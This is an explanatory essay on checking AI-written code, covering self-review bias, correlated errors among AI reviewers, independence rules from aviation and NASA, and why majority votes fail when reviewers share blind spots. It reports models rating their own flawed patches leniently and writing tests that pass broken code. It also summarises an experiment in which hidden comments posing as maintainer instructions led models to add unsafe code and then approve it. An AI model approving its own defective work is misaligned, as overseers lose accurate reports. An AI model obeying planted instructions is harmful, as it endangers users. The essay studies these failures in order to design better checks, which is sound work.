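# Independent Verification of AI-Generated Code and the Correlated Failures of Majority Voting

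## Why AI-written code needs a checker other than its author

In code review, a second person reads a change to a program before it goes into use. For decades that person was a colleague, and this worked because experienced engineers could read code faster than their juniors wrote it, according to *Agentic Code Review* (Osmani, 2026). AI coding agents, which are language models that can open files, edit them and run commands on their own, now write code faster than people can read it. Teams have therefore given much of the reviewing to agents too, but it is unclear how reliable an approval is when it comes from the model that wrote the code or a very similar one.

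The *producer* is the model or agent that wrote the code. A *validator* is anything that accepts or rejects code, whether a person, a model, a test suite or a proof checker, and a *reviewer* is a validator that does so by reading the code. The *specification* states what the code must do, separately from the code. With agents, it is often just the prompt. An *oracle* supplies the correct answer to compare an output with, and can be a table of worked cases, an older program that people trust, or the customer.

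A validator can accept defective code (a *miss*) or reject correct code (a *false alarm*). Neither rate means much alone, because a validator could avoid every miss by rejecting everything, or every false alarm by accepting everything. AI reviewers are prone to both errors. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) reports that they tend to over-criticise correct code when they judge it against its requirements, and that more elaborate prompts can make this worse.

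### How often agents review their own code

LeadDev, which publishes for engineering managers, surveyed 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe for its AI Code Review Report 2026, and 325 of them finished the questionnaire. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reported in November that 47% said their organisations rely on AI coding agents to review the code those agents wrote, and 45% named review capacity as the biggest single bottleneck in software delivery. Both figures help the business of the report's sponsor, CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review. In the same survey, 82% said that developers still review most or all AI-generated code by hand before it joins the shared codebase, so the 47% figure does not mean that nearly half of organisations let agents approve their own code without human oversight.

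How people supervise the AI reviewer matters more here. Some 74% of respondents said that a human always or usually verifies what an AI review tool flags. This removes false alarms but doesn't catch the defects the tool misses, because those are never flagged. Only 22% said that their organisations track the defects that reach production, where a miss would eventually show.

There is also evidence of strain on review beyond the sponsored survey. *What are code reviews even for?* (Houck, 2026) reports that at Meta, lines of code per change rose by 106% in a year and changes per developer per month rose by 51%. If the two increases multiply, each developer produced about three times as much code. Over the same period, the share of changes reviewed within 24 hours was falling. The Harvard economists Fiona Chen and James Stratton studied bottlenecks in software production using records of 720,542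 engineers at 655 firms. In *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*, Woodruff (2026) cites their paper to support his view that code now arrives faster than developers can read it, though he concedes that the paper refutes another of his claims.

### One function, three approvals

Take an invented example. An online shop asks an agent for a function that decides whether an order ships free, and gives it this rule: "Shipping is free for members and for orders of 50 euros or more within the country." The shop means that nothing ships free abroad. The producer takes "within the country" to limit only the orders of 50 euros or more, and writes:

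```python
def ships_free(member, total, domestic):
    return member or (total >= 50 and domestic)
```

The shop wanted `(member or total >= 50) and domestic`. The two versions agree in six of the eight possible cases (member or not, 50 euros reached or not, domestic or not). They differ only for members ordering from abroad, who wrongly get free shipping.

If an AI misreads a rule and then reviews its own code, it compares the code with its misreading. The code faithfully implements that misreading, so the two match and the AI accepts the code.

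Next the same model writes four tests. They cover a member at home, a large domestic order, a large foreign order from a non-member, and a member abroad with a 20-euro basket. All four pass. The last passes even though its input exposes the defect, because the model recorded the wrong answer, free shipping, as the expected one. In *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code*, Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026) call such tests "misguided" and found that models write more of them when they work from buggy code.

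Then a second reviewer, another model in a fresh session, receives the rule and the code. It may well object, but it could also accept, because the grammar of the rule permits the producer's reading, the code implements that reading, and four passing tests are consistent with it. If it accepts too, the result is a *joint miss*, in which two or more validators accept the same defective code, and the shop sees three approvals. Asking the shop what a member in another country should pay would have exposed the mistake at once.

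*From Faulty Claims to Incorrect Patches* (2026) examined the claims that coding agents make while they work, and found that agents misread requirements less often than they misjudge code: 5.5% of claims about the task were faulty, compared with 13.5% of claims about the existing code and 14.7% of claims about what the new code would do. Two-thirds of the misread requirements resemble the shipping example, in that the agent understands the requirement but applies it to more or fewer cases than the task intends. *How Specification Explicitness Shapes Failure in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) points out that a model may fill a gap in the prompt instead of asking about it, which adds to the risk.

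### The argument for a separate checker

AI-written code needs checking because its producers make mistakes. In *Do Coding Agents Catch Their Own Bugs?*, Patel, Liao and colleagues (2026) collected 212 pairs of changes from 35 open-source repositories, where the second change in each pair repaired defects that the first had introduced. They tested whether eleven models would foresee those problems, and the models dealt with between 6.13% and 24.53% of them. These cases are hard because the requirements did not mention the problems, but real software has many requirements that nobody wrote down.

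The next premise is that a check adds information only where it can fail differently from the producer. A little arithmetic makes this precise. Let *p* be the share of the producer's changes that are defective, *m* the chance that the validator misses a defect in one of them, and *f* its chance of a false alarm on a correct one. Among the changes that the validator accepts, the defective share is

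p·m / (p·m + (1 − p)(1 − f)).

If the miss rate *m* equals 1 − *f*, where *f* is the false-alarm rate, the validator accepts bad code as often as good code. The expression then reduces to *p*, and the check provides no information. In a hypothetical case where 10% of changes are defective, a validator with a 10% false-alarm rate and a 20% miss rate reduces the defective share among accepted changes from 10% to 2.4%.

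But the 20% has to be the validator's miss rate on this producer's defects. A team is more likely to know the miss rate on some general collection of bugs, which can be very different. If the validator makes the same mistakes as the producer and misses 80% of the producer's defects, a full review lowers the share by only one percentage point, to 9.0%.

When two validators accept a change, the record looks the same whether the change is correct or they share a blind spot and missed a defect. Telling these cases apart requires an oracle or a prior measurement of how often these particular validators err together.

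The value of a check therefore depends on both its accuracy and its independence. A coin flip is independent of every programmer but useless as a check. A reviewer from another developer can make code worse if it is the weaker judge. When GPT-5.5 reviewed and corrected programs by Claude Opus 4.7 in *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the share that worked fell from 91.4% to 82.8%. A perfect validator would make no errors, so it would not matter how similar it was to the code's author. Real checkers fall between the coin flip and the perfect validator, and the argument so far does not require the separate checker to be human.

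### Is checking easier than writing?

One could reply that the author can check its own code, because checking is easier than writing, just as a Sudoku that takes an evening to solve takes a minute to verify. *The Future of Facts* (2026) traces this idea to the psychology of memory, which distinguishes recognition from recall, and to complexity theory, where the P versus NP question concerns the difference between finding a solution and checking one.

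In *Hard2Verify* (2025), three models solved difficult mathematics problems and then graded their own solutions step by step. The share of steps they graded correctly, according to human annotators, was consistently higher than the share they had solved correctly. A grader that accepted every step would score exactly the share of correct steps, so this result shows only that the models rejected more incorrect steps than correct ones.

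*A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025), based on work at OpenAI, argues that checking code can take less effort than writing it, because writing a correct change often requires a broad search, while a single well-chosen test may expose a faulty one. The reviewer in that work uses the same underlying model as the code generator. It commented on 36% of the changes that the generator had written entirely by itself, and 46% of those comments led the author to alter the code, compared with 53% of comments on human-written changes. In the experiment by Xiang and colleagues, a second pass over its own drafts also raised GPT-5.5's success rate from 71.6% to 84.5%.

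The objection is right that a model can catch some mistakes in its own work, often with little effort, but others remain. In that experiment, Claude Opus 4.7 gained nothing overall from self-review because it fixed three of its ten failed drafts but broke three that had worked. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) studied 37 models on tasks other than code in *When Does Verification Pay Off?* They suspect that strong models already check themselves while they solve, so a further check adds little. They also found that better solvers were more likely to accept their own wrong answers. When Trębacz and colleagues cut the reviewer's thinking budget, its detection of known issues dropped faster on model-written code than on human-written code. Their test set included only issues that people had already identified, so it could not count defects that both the model and the people had missed.

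A more basic difficulty is that the producer may not know exactly what the code is supposed to do. A Sudoku is easy to check because the rules are complete and the checker has them. In the shipping example, the producer can just as easily compare the code with its reading of the rule, but that reading is wrong, and the producer has no other record of what the shop intended.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, compared how well models judge a given program with how well they write the standard for judging it. They scored both tasks by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both misses and false alarms. Models that scored 0.74 to 0.90 at judging programs wrote test suites that accepted only 19% to 42% of correct solutions, because the tests imposed requirements that the specification never stated. Those models answered without extended reasoning. Reasoning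 narrowed the gap for one stronger model, Opus, but did not help GPT-5.1. Checking is easier than writing when the standard already exists, but with AI-written code, much of the checker's work is establishing the standard.

### Strong models and textbook bugs

A bolder objection is that, even if all this is true, it hardly matters any more, because strong models now catch most textbook bugs, whoever wrote them. This objection has considerable merit. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of the field, concludes that the best AI systems find bugs better than earlier automated tools. It cites Daniel Stenberg, the leader of the data-transfer program curl, who reported in February 2026 that the project had fixed more than a hundred issues flagged by AI tools, including some that conventional analysers could not find.

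Anthropic also uses separate checkers for AI-written code. Osmani, Lunt and Wang (2026) write in *How the Claude Code team does code review* that Claude produces about 90% of the code of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, and that machines do most of the reviewing. From June to September 2026, the number of merged changes more than doubled, while the share that the team had to revert fell by more than 40%. This suggests that machine review is more than a formality. It is weaker evidence for letting an author check itself, since the team has a second agent review each change in a fresh context, then adds automated tests, a security review, human approval for riskier changes and a gradual release. The totals don't show which of these layers reduced the share of reverted changes.

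*The End of Code Review* goes further and argues for dropping human review altogether. Allspaw (2026) disagrees in *There is more to code review than (automatable) detection*. He replies that when an experienced engineer cannot follow a change, the confusion is itself a finding, and a model that can process any code will not provide it. This seems right, but it concerns the difference between human and machine reviewers. Even if *The End of Code Review* were correct, one would still have to ask whether the agent that approves a change can fail differently from the agent that wrote it.

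The larger weakness of the objection is that a long list of confirmed bugs, such as the hundred fixes in curl, doesn't show how many defects the tools missed. *CR-Bench-v2* (2026) measured this by testing review agents on 584 changes with a known defect in each, and the best systems found about a third. Google's Gemini Code Assist made comments that were useful 78.0% of the time but detected only 8.1% of the known defects, so a team that judged it by its comments would have been badly misled. Two of the three review set-ups could not run the code, which probably lowered their scores. However, the repositories are public and may have been in the models' training data, which would have raised the scores.

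*PROBE* (2026) had ten models search whole repositories for bugs, and none found more than 20.8% of those that the maintainers had fixed. A panel of other models judged most of the reported bugs to be real. The models tended to report local faults such as wrong arithmetic or a bad comparison, the textbook bugs that the objection refers to, whereas maintainers more often fixed incomplete handling of inputs and errors in the software's public interface. If models have the same tendency when they check their own code, a second pass by the model that wrote it will mostly cover the same faults as the first, and the remaining defects will tend to be ones that this model is poor at detecting.

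## What makes a checker independent

Two validators have *independent errors* when a mistake by one doesn't change the chance of a mistake by the other. The chance that both miss a defect is then the product of their miss rates, so if each misses 20% of defects, both miss 4%. If they always miss the same defects, both miss 20%, and the second validator catches nothing that the first missed.

Reviewers who never communicate can still make correlated errors. Suppose half of all defects are easy to spot and half are hard, and each of two reviewers misses 5% of the easy ones and 35% of the hard ones, or 20% overall. Even if their misses are independent within each kind, both reviewers will miss the same defect 6.25% of the time, rather than the 4% expected if their errors were independent overall, because both do worse on the hard half.

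The same reasoning applies to a producer and its validator. In *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, a paper on AI in software security, Ghanem (2026) writes the chance that the producer introduces a flaw and the validator misses it as the producer's flaw rate times the validator's miss rate, plus a covariance that is positive when both have trouble with the same cases. Ghanem argues that a shared model increases this covariance because the model tends not to flag the patterns it tends to write. A reviewer's independence therefore depends on the producer, since a reviewer may be independent of one producer but share the blind spots of another.

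To measure independence, Ghanem proposes dividing the validator's miss rate on the producer's own flaws by its miss rate on flaws planted without the producer's involvement. A ratio of 1 indicates independence. A validator that misses 20% of planted bugs but 80% of the producer's has a ratio of 4. However, the producer's flaws may be subtler than the planted ones, which would raise the ratio for every validator. Running several validators on the same two sets of flaws would help distinguish a blind spot shared with the producer from flaws that are harder for any validator to find.

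### Separation, diversity and disagreement

Separation, diversity and disagreement can each occur without independent errors, though people often infer independence from them because they are easier to see. *Separation* means that different people or sessions do the work, *diversity* means that they use different methods or models, and *disagreement* means that they reach different verdicts. Any of these can also occur without the others.

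In the shipping example, a fresh session of the producer's model would be separate, but it could still accept the misread rule. The producer's review and tests were diverse because they were two different methods, but they ran in one session and shared the misreading.

Two verdicts can disagree often without being independent. Suppose one reviewer gives both a strict and a lenient verdict on each change in the same session. The strict verdict misses 10% of defects, and the lenient one misses 40%, including every defect the strict one misses. The verdicts differ on 30% of defects, but both miss the same 10%. If they were independent, both would miss only 4%.

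Errors can also be independent without separation or diversity. If a checker misses 5% of defects purely at random, two identical runs would both miss only 0.25% of defects, even though their verdicts would match on about 90% of defects. Few real checkers err so randomly. Teams use separation and diversity to try to make errors less alike, and they can tell whether this worked only by measuring the joint miss rate, which is the share of defects that both checks miss.

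### Ways to separate a checker from the producer

The easiest way to separate a checker from the producer is to start it in a new context. A coding session contains the producer's conversation, reasons and tests, and a reviewer in a fresh session sees none of these unless someone passes them on. Sion and April (2026) tested this in *Who Verifies the Builder?* on three small Python services with 46 seeded defects. Claude Sonnet 5.5 built each service and wrote tests for it, which caught 85.1% of the defects. The same model in a fresh context wrote tests that caught 95.4%. The fresh verifier had the higher catch rate on 11 defects, the builder had the higher rate on one, and they tied on the other 34.

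The gap came from behaviour that the builder had implemented correctly but never tested. In the payments service, the key that prevents a double payment had to be tied to the user, not the login session. The builder got this right in every run, but its tests would not have caught a later change that broke it. Some of the gain may come from extra effort rather than fresh context, because the fresh verifier worked in two stages and could add tests after seeing altered copies of the program that its first tests had failed to catch. Since every program the builder wrote was correct, the experiment could not show whether a fresh context helps against a shared misreading.

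A reviewer's independence also depends on whether it can see its own earlier reviews. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) had a model review its work and then review it again in the same conversation. The second pass scored an F1 of 21.7%, against 28.6% for a single review in a fresh session. An earlier preprint by Song reported that repeated rounds increased false findings by 62% without catching more errors. The prompt may be partly responsible, since it told the model that something might have been missed and asked it to concentrate on parts it had not flagged. Given that prompt, a reviewer that has already listed its best findings will tend to offer weaker ones.

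A checker's independence depends partly on what it sees before checking and on who controls it. Song describes a pilot in which a worker, a verifier and a director formed a chain, and the later agents merely confirmed the earlier conclusions they could see. Calling an agent a "verifier" evidently does little if it starts from another agent's answer. Ghanem makes a similar point about people, who are no longer independent of a machine's verdict if they read it before forming their own view. Sion and April add that the producer's control loop should not start, configure or stop the verifier, and that the verifier should have no stake in the producer's success.

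Song withheld the original request from the outside reviewers and gave them only the finished work. F1 rose by 3.0 points for the weakest model and 2.2 for the middle one, and fell by 0.2 for the strongest. Song did not test these differences for significance, and the largest shrinks to 0.9 points if failed sessions count as empty reviews. For code, withholding the request removes information the reviewer needs, because nobody could tell from the shipping function alone what a member abroad should pay.

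Sion and April instead withheld the code. Their verifier first wrote tests from the specification, knowing only the name of the class under test, and this stage alone caught 90.6% of the seeded defects. Five points in one service's specification were deliberately left open. The verifier asked about two of them in most runs, while the builder and a verifier that could read the code from the start never asked about either.

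A more drastic step is to switch to another developer's model, but that model may be less independent than it seems. According to Ghanem, two AI roles can share training data, a common ancestor model, training methods, tools and prompts, the method of checking, and the standard they check against. Another developer's model was trained with different methods and perhaps has a different ancestor, but it probably learned from much of the same public code. Ghanem cites an analysis of some 331,000 C programs written by nine models, which found that at least 62% of the programs were vulnerable and that the models made broadly the same errors. A static analyser or proof checker is more independent because it does not rely on what a model has learned about normal code, though it checks only the properties that someone has specified.

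### Independence between organisations

Industries that depend on safe software made rules about who may check it long before AI wrote code. DO-178C is the main document that aviation authorities use when they approve software for commercial aircraft. It sets objectives according to how bad a failure would be, from Level A, where a failure may kill people and usually destroys the aircraft, to Level E, where it has no effect on safety. The FAA's advisory circular *AC 20-115D* (2017) tells applicants to satisfy every objective for their software's level.

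Some of those objectives must be met "with independence", meaning that the person who verifies an item did not write it and that the applicant documents this. Rapita Systems' *DO-178C Guidance* counts 33 such objectives among the 71 at Level A, and 5 among the 26 at Level D; other published counts are slightly lower, with 30 at Level A. The previous edition, DO-178B, allowed an automated tool to provide the independence in some cases, but applicants had to qualify any tool that replaced human review by showing that it was reliable.

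IEEE 1012, a general standard for verification and validation that IEEE (2025) last published in its 2024 edition, goes further. It distinguishes three kinds of independence, and the full form of independent verification requires all of them. NASA's *IV&V Surveillance*, a handbook page, reproduces the agency's own definitions of the three:

- Technical independence: the people who analyse the system took no part in developing it, and they form their own understanding of the problem.
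- Managerial independence: they belong to a different organisation, and they decide for themselves what to examine, by which methods and when.
- Financial independence: a group outside the development organisation controls the budget, so that nobody can starve the analysis of money.

The National Academies' *Independent Verification and Validation of Critical Software*, a chapter of a 1993 report on the Space Shuttle's software, describes how much organisations separate checkers from developers in practice. On the Trident submarine programme, one naval laboratory wrote the software and an independent one checked it. At the other extreme, "embedded" checkers sit beside the developers, report to the same level of management and use the same checklists. The chapter warns that such a team may unconsciously approve faulty group decisions. A review agent resembles this embedded form when the coding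 agent launches it and writes its prompt.

However, the Air Force told the committee that the farther the checkers were from daily development, the longer their findings took to reach the developers. According to the chapter, a fault in a compiler or simulator that both teams use can hide errors from both, so the checkers should test shared tools separately.

A shared AI model is a shared tool of this kind, and the standards do not address it. Two companies with separate staff, managers and budgets can license the same model, one to write the code and the other to check it. Ghanem argues that they would satisfy IEEE 1012 and still have the same blind spots. The three kinds of independence were always indirect signs that errors would not coincide, and they worked tolerably well for people. Managerial and financial independence still help against pressure to approve, but they do not prevent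 two copies of a model from misreading the same sentence.

### A second review by another model

If a shared model is the problem, a reviewer from another developer should help. Song's experiment directly tests this idea, although only a third of its material is code. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 artifacts in Korean: ten Python functions or classes, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts. According to Song's logs, the same model then planted 150 errors, five in each artifact. Each of the five was of a different type, such as a factual error, an internal contradiction or a missing function. Song compared ten ways of reviewing the artifacts, using each in three sessions per artifact, for 900 sessions in all. A program matched the findings to the planted errors.

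| Reviewer | Sees the original request | Precision (%) | Recall (%) | F1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | yes | 28.6 | 38.4 | 32.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | no | 27.5 | 39.8 | 32.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | no | 29.2 | 29.3 | 29.0 |
| Claude, fresh session | no | 31.5 | 27.1 | 28.6 |
| Claude, original session | yes | 26.2 | 28.3 | 27.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | no | 34.2 | 23.9 | 27.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | yes | 30.6 | 24.9 | 26.8 |
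| Gemini 2.5 Flash | yes | 35.1 | 20.0 | 24.0 |
| Claude, fresh session as sub-agent | yes | 27.4 | 21.8 | 23.8 |
| Claude, original session, second pass | yes | 21.0 | 22.7 | 21.7 |

Recall is the share of planted errors that a review found, and precision is the share of its findings that matched a planted error. Measured precision is too low because genuine errors that nobody had planted did not count as matches. Of the nine other set-ups, only the second pass differed significantly from Claude's review in a fresh session. GPT-5.4's lead of 3.7 points was not significant, nor was the 1.5-point difference between Claude in a fresh session and Claude in the original one.

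Combining reviews made a larger difference. One fresh Claude review and one GPT-5.4 review, neither with access to the request, together matched 85 of the 150 errors (56.7%), while two fresh Claude reviews matched 64 (42.7%). The 14-point gap is significant (95% confidence interval 6.7 to 22.0). These are the highest figures Song obtained by pairing different runs. The lowest were 44.7% for the mixed pair and 30.0% for the Claude pair, so the gap does not depend on a single favorable pairing.

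But two GPT-5.4 reviews did nearly as well as the mixed pair. On the 29 artifacts where no session had failed, they matched 76 of 145 errors, against 82 for the mixed pair. The difference of 4.1 points is not significant (interval −2.1 to 10.3). In the main comparison, the single GPT-5.4 review matched 64 errors, as many as the two Claude reviews together. Much of the benefit of adding GPT-5.4 may therefore come from its being a better reviewer of these artifacts.

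This is why the experiment cannot separate capability from independence. Replacing a Claude review with a GPT-5.4 review changes the developer, the training and the quality of the reviewer at once, and a stronger reviewer would find more errors even if its blind spots were similar to Claude's. The good result for two GPT-5.4 reviews does not prove that capability is the cause either, since both reviews came from a model other than the producer. Reversing the roles, with GPT-5.4 writing and both models reviewing, would help. If Claude then did better than GPT-5.4, that would be evidence for independence, and if GPT-5.4 still did better, that would be evidence for capability. Song recommends a design that varies the producer, the reviewer and the context separately.

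The two models did not miss errors independently. In the main comparison, Claude missed 94 of the 150 errors and GPT-5.4 missed 86. If their misses had been independent, about 54 errors would have been missed by both, but the actual number was 65. Their findings still overlapped less than those of two sessions of one model. On average, two fresh Claude reviews shared 52.2% of the errors that either found, while a fresh Claude review and a GPT-5.4 review with the request shared 46.1%. That difference is modest and could partly reflect how many errors each reviewer found.

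The case for an outside reviewer was even weaker for code. On the ten Python artifacts, Claude in a fresh session had the highest F1 of the models compared, at 40.7% against 37.2% for GPT-5.4 with the request. On the tutorials, however, all six outside set-ups beat all four Claude set-ups. Song also attributed 9.4% of the outside reviewers' false findings to the reviewer's own training. Most of these were claims that some feature or tool of the producer did not exist.

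Song reports serious gaps in the records. An agent transcribed the results of all 360 sessions in which Claude reviewed its own work, and no raw output survives. In one run, 92% of the descriptions of findings appear word for word in the script that wrote the files, so Song could not confirm that the run's 30 sessions were real reviews and excluded them. Another 14 sessions with outside models had crashed or returned unreadable output, but an earlier analysis had counted them as reviews that found nothing. Song excluded these too, which left 856 sessions. The remaining Claude records, including those behind the 42.7%, are unverified.

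The matching program could also have favoured one side. It credited a finding if the line number was right, even when the description was wrong. It also looked for Korean keywords, which would count against Claude because 20 of its 30 reviews in the main run were in English. GPT-5.4 ran in a tool that can read files, and nobody recorded which folder it could access, so it might in principle have seen the answers, though none of its findings mention them. Song also applied the comparison to public data from another benchmark, where the mixed pair gained only 0.5 points, with an interval that included zero.

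Sion and April got the opposite result when they changed the model. GPT-5.5 caught 85.1% of the seeded defects in Claude's services, no more than the builder's own tests, while a fresh session of Claude caught 95.4%. Claude did better on thirteen defects, and GPT-5.5 did better on none. This study has the same weakness of comparing only one pair of models, and GPT-5.5 also used only a little over half as many tokens as Claude. The two experiments suggest that a team should find out which model reviews its kind of code well before treating a reviewer from a different developer as an advantage.

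### Models judging their own code

A model that reviews its own work has the same blind spots it had when writing it, and might also be biased towards it. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) tested ten models for this bias. Each model wrote a patch (a set of edits to existing code) and rated it in the same response or in its next one. The model also rated the same patch when the user supplied it in a new conversation.

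Khullar and colleagues had models rate how likely patches to real open-source projects were to be correct, and used the projects' own test suites to determine which ones were. They measured the ratings by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct patch scores higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one, where 0.5 is guessing. AUROC was 0.99 when the model rated the patch in a new conversation, 0.92 when it did so in the response after the patch, and 0.89 when it did so in the same response. Within the same conversation, ratings rose mainly for incorrect patches, which are the ones a checker most needs to catch.

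In another test, the researchers hid comments in the code, disguised as instructions from the project's maintainers to add something unsafe, such as a database query open to attack. They kept only the patches in which the model had obeyed, then asked it whether to approve the change. In one setting, the model was five times as likely to approve an insecure patch when it appeared as the model's own earlier work.

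In a new conversation, telling a model that it had written the patch typically moved its average rating by less than half a point out of ten. The bias arose when the patch appeared in one of the model's own turns, and it was strongest when the model really had written the patch. Letting the model reason more did not reliably help. A team could easily miss the problem if it tests the reviewer on stored code by other authors, because the bias is much weaker there.

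The test conversations were short, and an AUROC of 0.99 suggests the bad patches were easy to recognise, so the size of the effect may differ in long coding sessions. Pasting the patch into a new conversation is still a simple remedy.

A model checking its own code in a new conversation might still recognise the code and favour it. Earlier work found that models prefer their own text summaries, and that the preference grows with their ability to recognise them. *Style, Not Self* (Barkhordar and Thapa, 2026) examined this for code, using short Python exercises. Five models were shown one solution at a time and asked, "did you generate this code?" Balanced accuracy, the average of a model's success rates on its own code and on other code, was between 49% and 58%, where guessing scores 50%. GPT-5 never said that a solution was its own. When the models had to pick their own solution from a pair,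 most of them tended to pick the longer one, so models that write long solutions seemed to recognise their own code, while those that write short ones seemed to do worse than chance.

The researchers then asked models which of two solutions was better, without saying which model had written each. They found only one clear case of self-preference: Claude Haiku 4.5 chose its own solution over one by DeepSeek-V3 75.2% of the time, while Gemini 2.5 Flash, judging the same pairs, chose Claude's 63.4% of the time. Claude's solutions usually had docstrings, short descriptions at the top of a function, and DeepSeek's often did not. When only one solution had a docstring, Claude picked that solution 84% of the time. Claude also favoured documented code when both solutions came from other models.

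Barkhordar and Thapa next removed docstrings, comments and type annotations and gave the variables neutral names, which did not change whether any program passed its tests. Claude's preference of 11.8 points relative to Gemini fell to −1.1, so it had depended largely on style. A simple trained classifier could still tell most pairs of models apart by their code, but the models themselves did not use the remaining differences. The solutions averaged 7 to 20 lines, and most of the models tested were small or fast. Larger models, or models trained to recognise their own code, may do better.

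Khullar and colleagues compared ratings of the same patch, docstrings included, so style cannot explain their result. The two studies are compatible. A model rates code more leniently when the code appears in its own part of the conversation, while in a new conversation it mostly favors code written in the style it prefers. A team can address the leniency by starting a new session, and the preference for documentation by removing comments and docstrings before the review. However, a docstring may be the only written statement of what a function should do, and without it a reviewer cannot notice that the code does something else.

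## How shared errors weaken a majority vote

A team that doubts one AI reviewer can run several and accept the majority verdict. The usual mathematical argument for this dates from 1785, when the Marquis de Condorcet calculated how likely a jury is to reach the right verdict by majority vote. His result assumes that voters make errors independently, and much of the benefit is lost when they tend to make the same ones.

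### Condorcet's jury theorem

The theorem concerns a choice between two options, one of which is correct. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) sets it out, it assumes that every voter has the same chance of being right, that this chance is above one half, and that the voters' errors are independent. Under these assumptions, the majority becomes more reliable as voters join, provided their number stays odd to avoid ties, and its chance of being right approaches certainty.

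Let each of *n* voters be right with probability *c*. The chance that exactly *i* of them are right is C(n, i)·cⁱ·(1 − c)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, where C(n, i) is the number of ways to pick *i* voters out of *n*. Adding up the cases in which more than half are right gives

P(majority right) = Σ C(n, i)·cⁱ·(1 − c)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, for *i* from (n + 1)/2 to *n*.

Under these assumptions, a large group's majority vote can be very accurate even if each voter is barely better than chance. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012), in *Epistemic Democracy with Defensible Premises*, calculate that the majority of 100,000 voters who are each right 51% of the time would be wrong about once in eight billion decisions. They take this as a sign that something is wrong with the assumptions.

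If three validators vote on a code change and each independently misses 10% of defects, the majority misses 2.8% of them. Exactly two validators miss a defect with probability 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 = 2.7%, and all three miss it with probability 0.1³ = 0.1%. With five such validators, the majority misses 0.86% of defects.

The assumption that voters are right more often than not must hold for defective code alone. A validator that approves nearly everything will be right most of the time if most code is correct, but it will miss most defects. Even the best review agents in *CR-Bench-v2* missed about two-thirds of the known defects. If three validators with that miss rate voted independently, the majority would miss 74% of defects, more than a single validator would.

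### A blind spot that every voter shares

Now suppose each of the three validators still misses 10% of defects, but half of each validator's misses have a common cause, such as an ambiguous sentence in the specification that all three misread in the same way. All three then miss the same 5% of defects. They err independently on the other 95%, and each misses 5.26% of those, which keeps its total miss rate at 10% (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.0526 = 0.10).

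The majority misses every defect in the shared blind spot. Of the remaining defects it misses 3 × 0.0526² − 2 × 0.0526³, or 0.80%. In total it misses 5% + 0.95 × 0.80%, or about 5.8% of defects, roughly twice as many as under independence. Larger panels fall further behind:

| Validators | Majority misses, independent errors | Majority misses, 5% shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
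| 3 | 2.8% | 5.8% |
| 5 | 0.86% | 5.1% |
| 7 | 0.27% | 5.02% |

Adding voters reduces only the misses that are not shared. The total miss rate can't fall below 5%, because a vote can't reject a defect that every voter accepts. A team that tests its validators one at a time won't see the problem, because each still misses exactly 10%.

Engineers who build redundant hardware call this common-mode failure. They often measure it with a β-factor, the probability that when one component fails, the others fail from the same cause. The β-factor in the example is 0.5. *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures* (Littlewood, 1996) cites hardware data that put it between 0.07 and 0.4. The paper also describes a system that needs two of its three components to work and may fail at most once in a thousand demands. If the components failed independently, each could have a failure probability of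 1.8%. With a realistic allowance for common causes, that probability must be below 0.5%.

### What a unanimous approval is worth

Shared errors do even more damage when every validator approves, which is the case that looks safest. Suppose 2,000 of 10,000 changes are defective, and each validator also wrongly flags 10% of the correct changes, independently of the others. All three then approve 0.9³ = 72.9% of the 8,000 correct changes, or 5,832.

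If their misses are independent, they also approve 0.1³ of the defective changes, or 2 changes. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a unanimously approved change is defective is then 2/5,834, or about 0.03%. With the shared blind spot, they approve about 100 defective changes, and the chance rises about fiftyfold to 100/5,932, or about 1.7%, even though each validator's miss rate and false-alarm rate stay the same.

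One validator would approve 7,200 correct changes and 200 defective ones, so 2.7% of its approvals would be wrong. Requiring two further approvals would reduce that figure almost eightyfold if misses were independent, but with the blind spot it falls by little more than a third. Requiring still more approvals eventually raises the figure again. It is 2.1% when five validators must all approve, because the 100 shared defects still get through while independent false alarms remove more of the correct code.

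The same pattern appears in practice, at least outside code. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine AI models judge whether one sentence follows from another. Their unanimous verdicts were right 90.9% of the time, compared with the 99.99% expected if their errors were independent.

### How often two validators miss the same defect

A blind spot that every validator shares is an extreme case. More often, two validators' blind spots overlap only in part, and the error correlation ρ measures how much. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) uses ρ to calculate how often two AI models accept the same false claim, and the same derivation applies directly to how often two validators miss the same defect.

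Let M₁ be 1 when one validator misses a defect and 0 when it catches it, and let M₂ do the same for the other validator. Their averages are the miss rates p₁ and p₂. The product M₁M₂ is 1 only when both miss, so its average is the joint-miss rate. The covariance of M₁ and M₂ is the average of the product minus the product of the averages, that is, P(joint miss) − p₁p₂. The correlation ρ is this covariance divided by the two standard deviations, √(p₁(1 − p₁)) and √(p₂(1 − p₂)). Rearranging gives

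P(joint miss) = p₁p₂ + ρ·√(p₁(1 − p₁)·p₂(1 − p₂)).

The term p₁p₂ is the rate under independence, and the other term is the excess from correlated errors. In the blind-spot example, any two validators both miss 5.26% of defects instead of 1%, so ρ is 0.47.

However strongly their errors are correlated, two validators can't jointly miss more defects than the better one misses alone, so the joint-miss rate is at most min(p₁, p₂). Gorbett and colleagues give the example of validators with error rates of 10% and 5%. If the errors were independent, they would coincide 0.5% of the time, but the actual rate could be as high as 5%. Knowing each validator's accuracy therefore leaves a tenfold uncertainty in the joint-miss rate.

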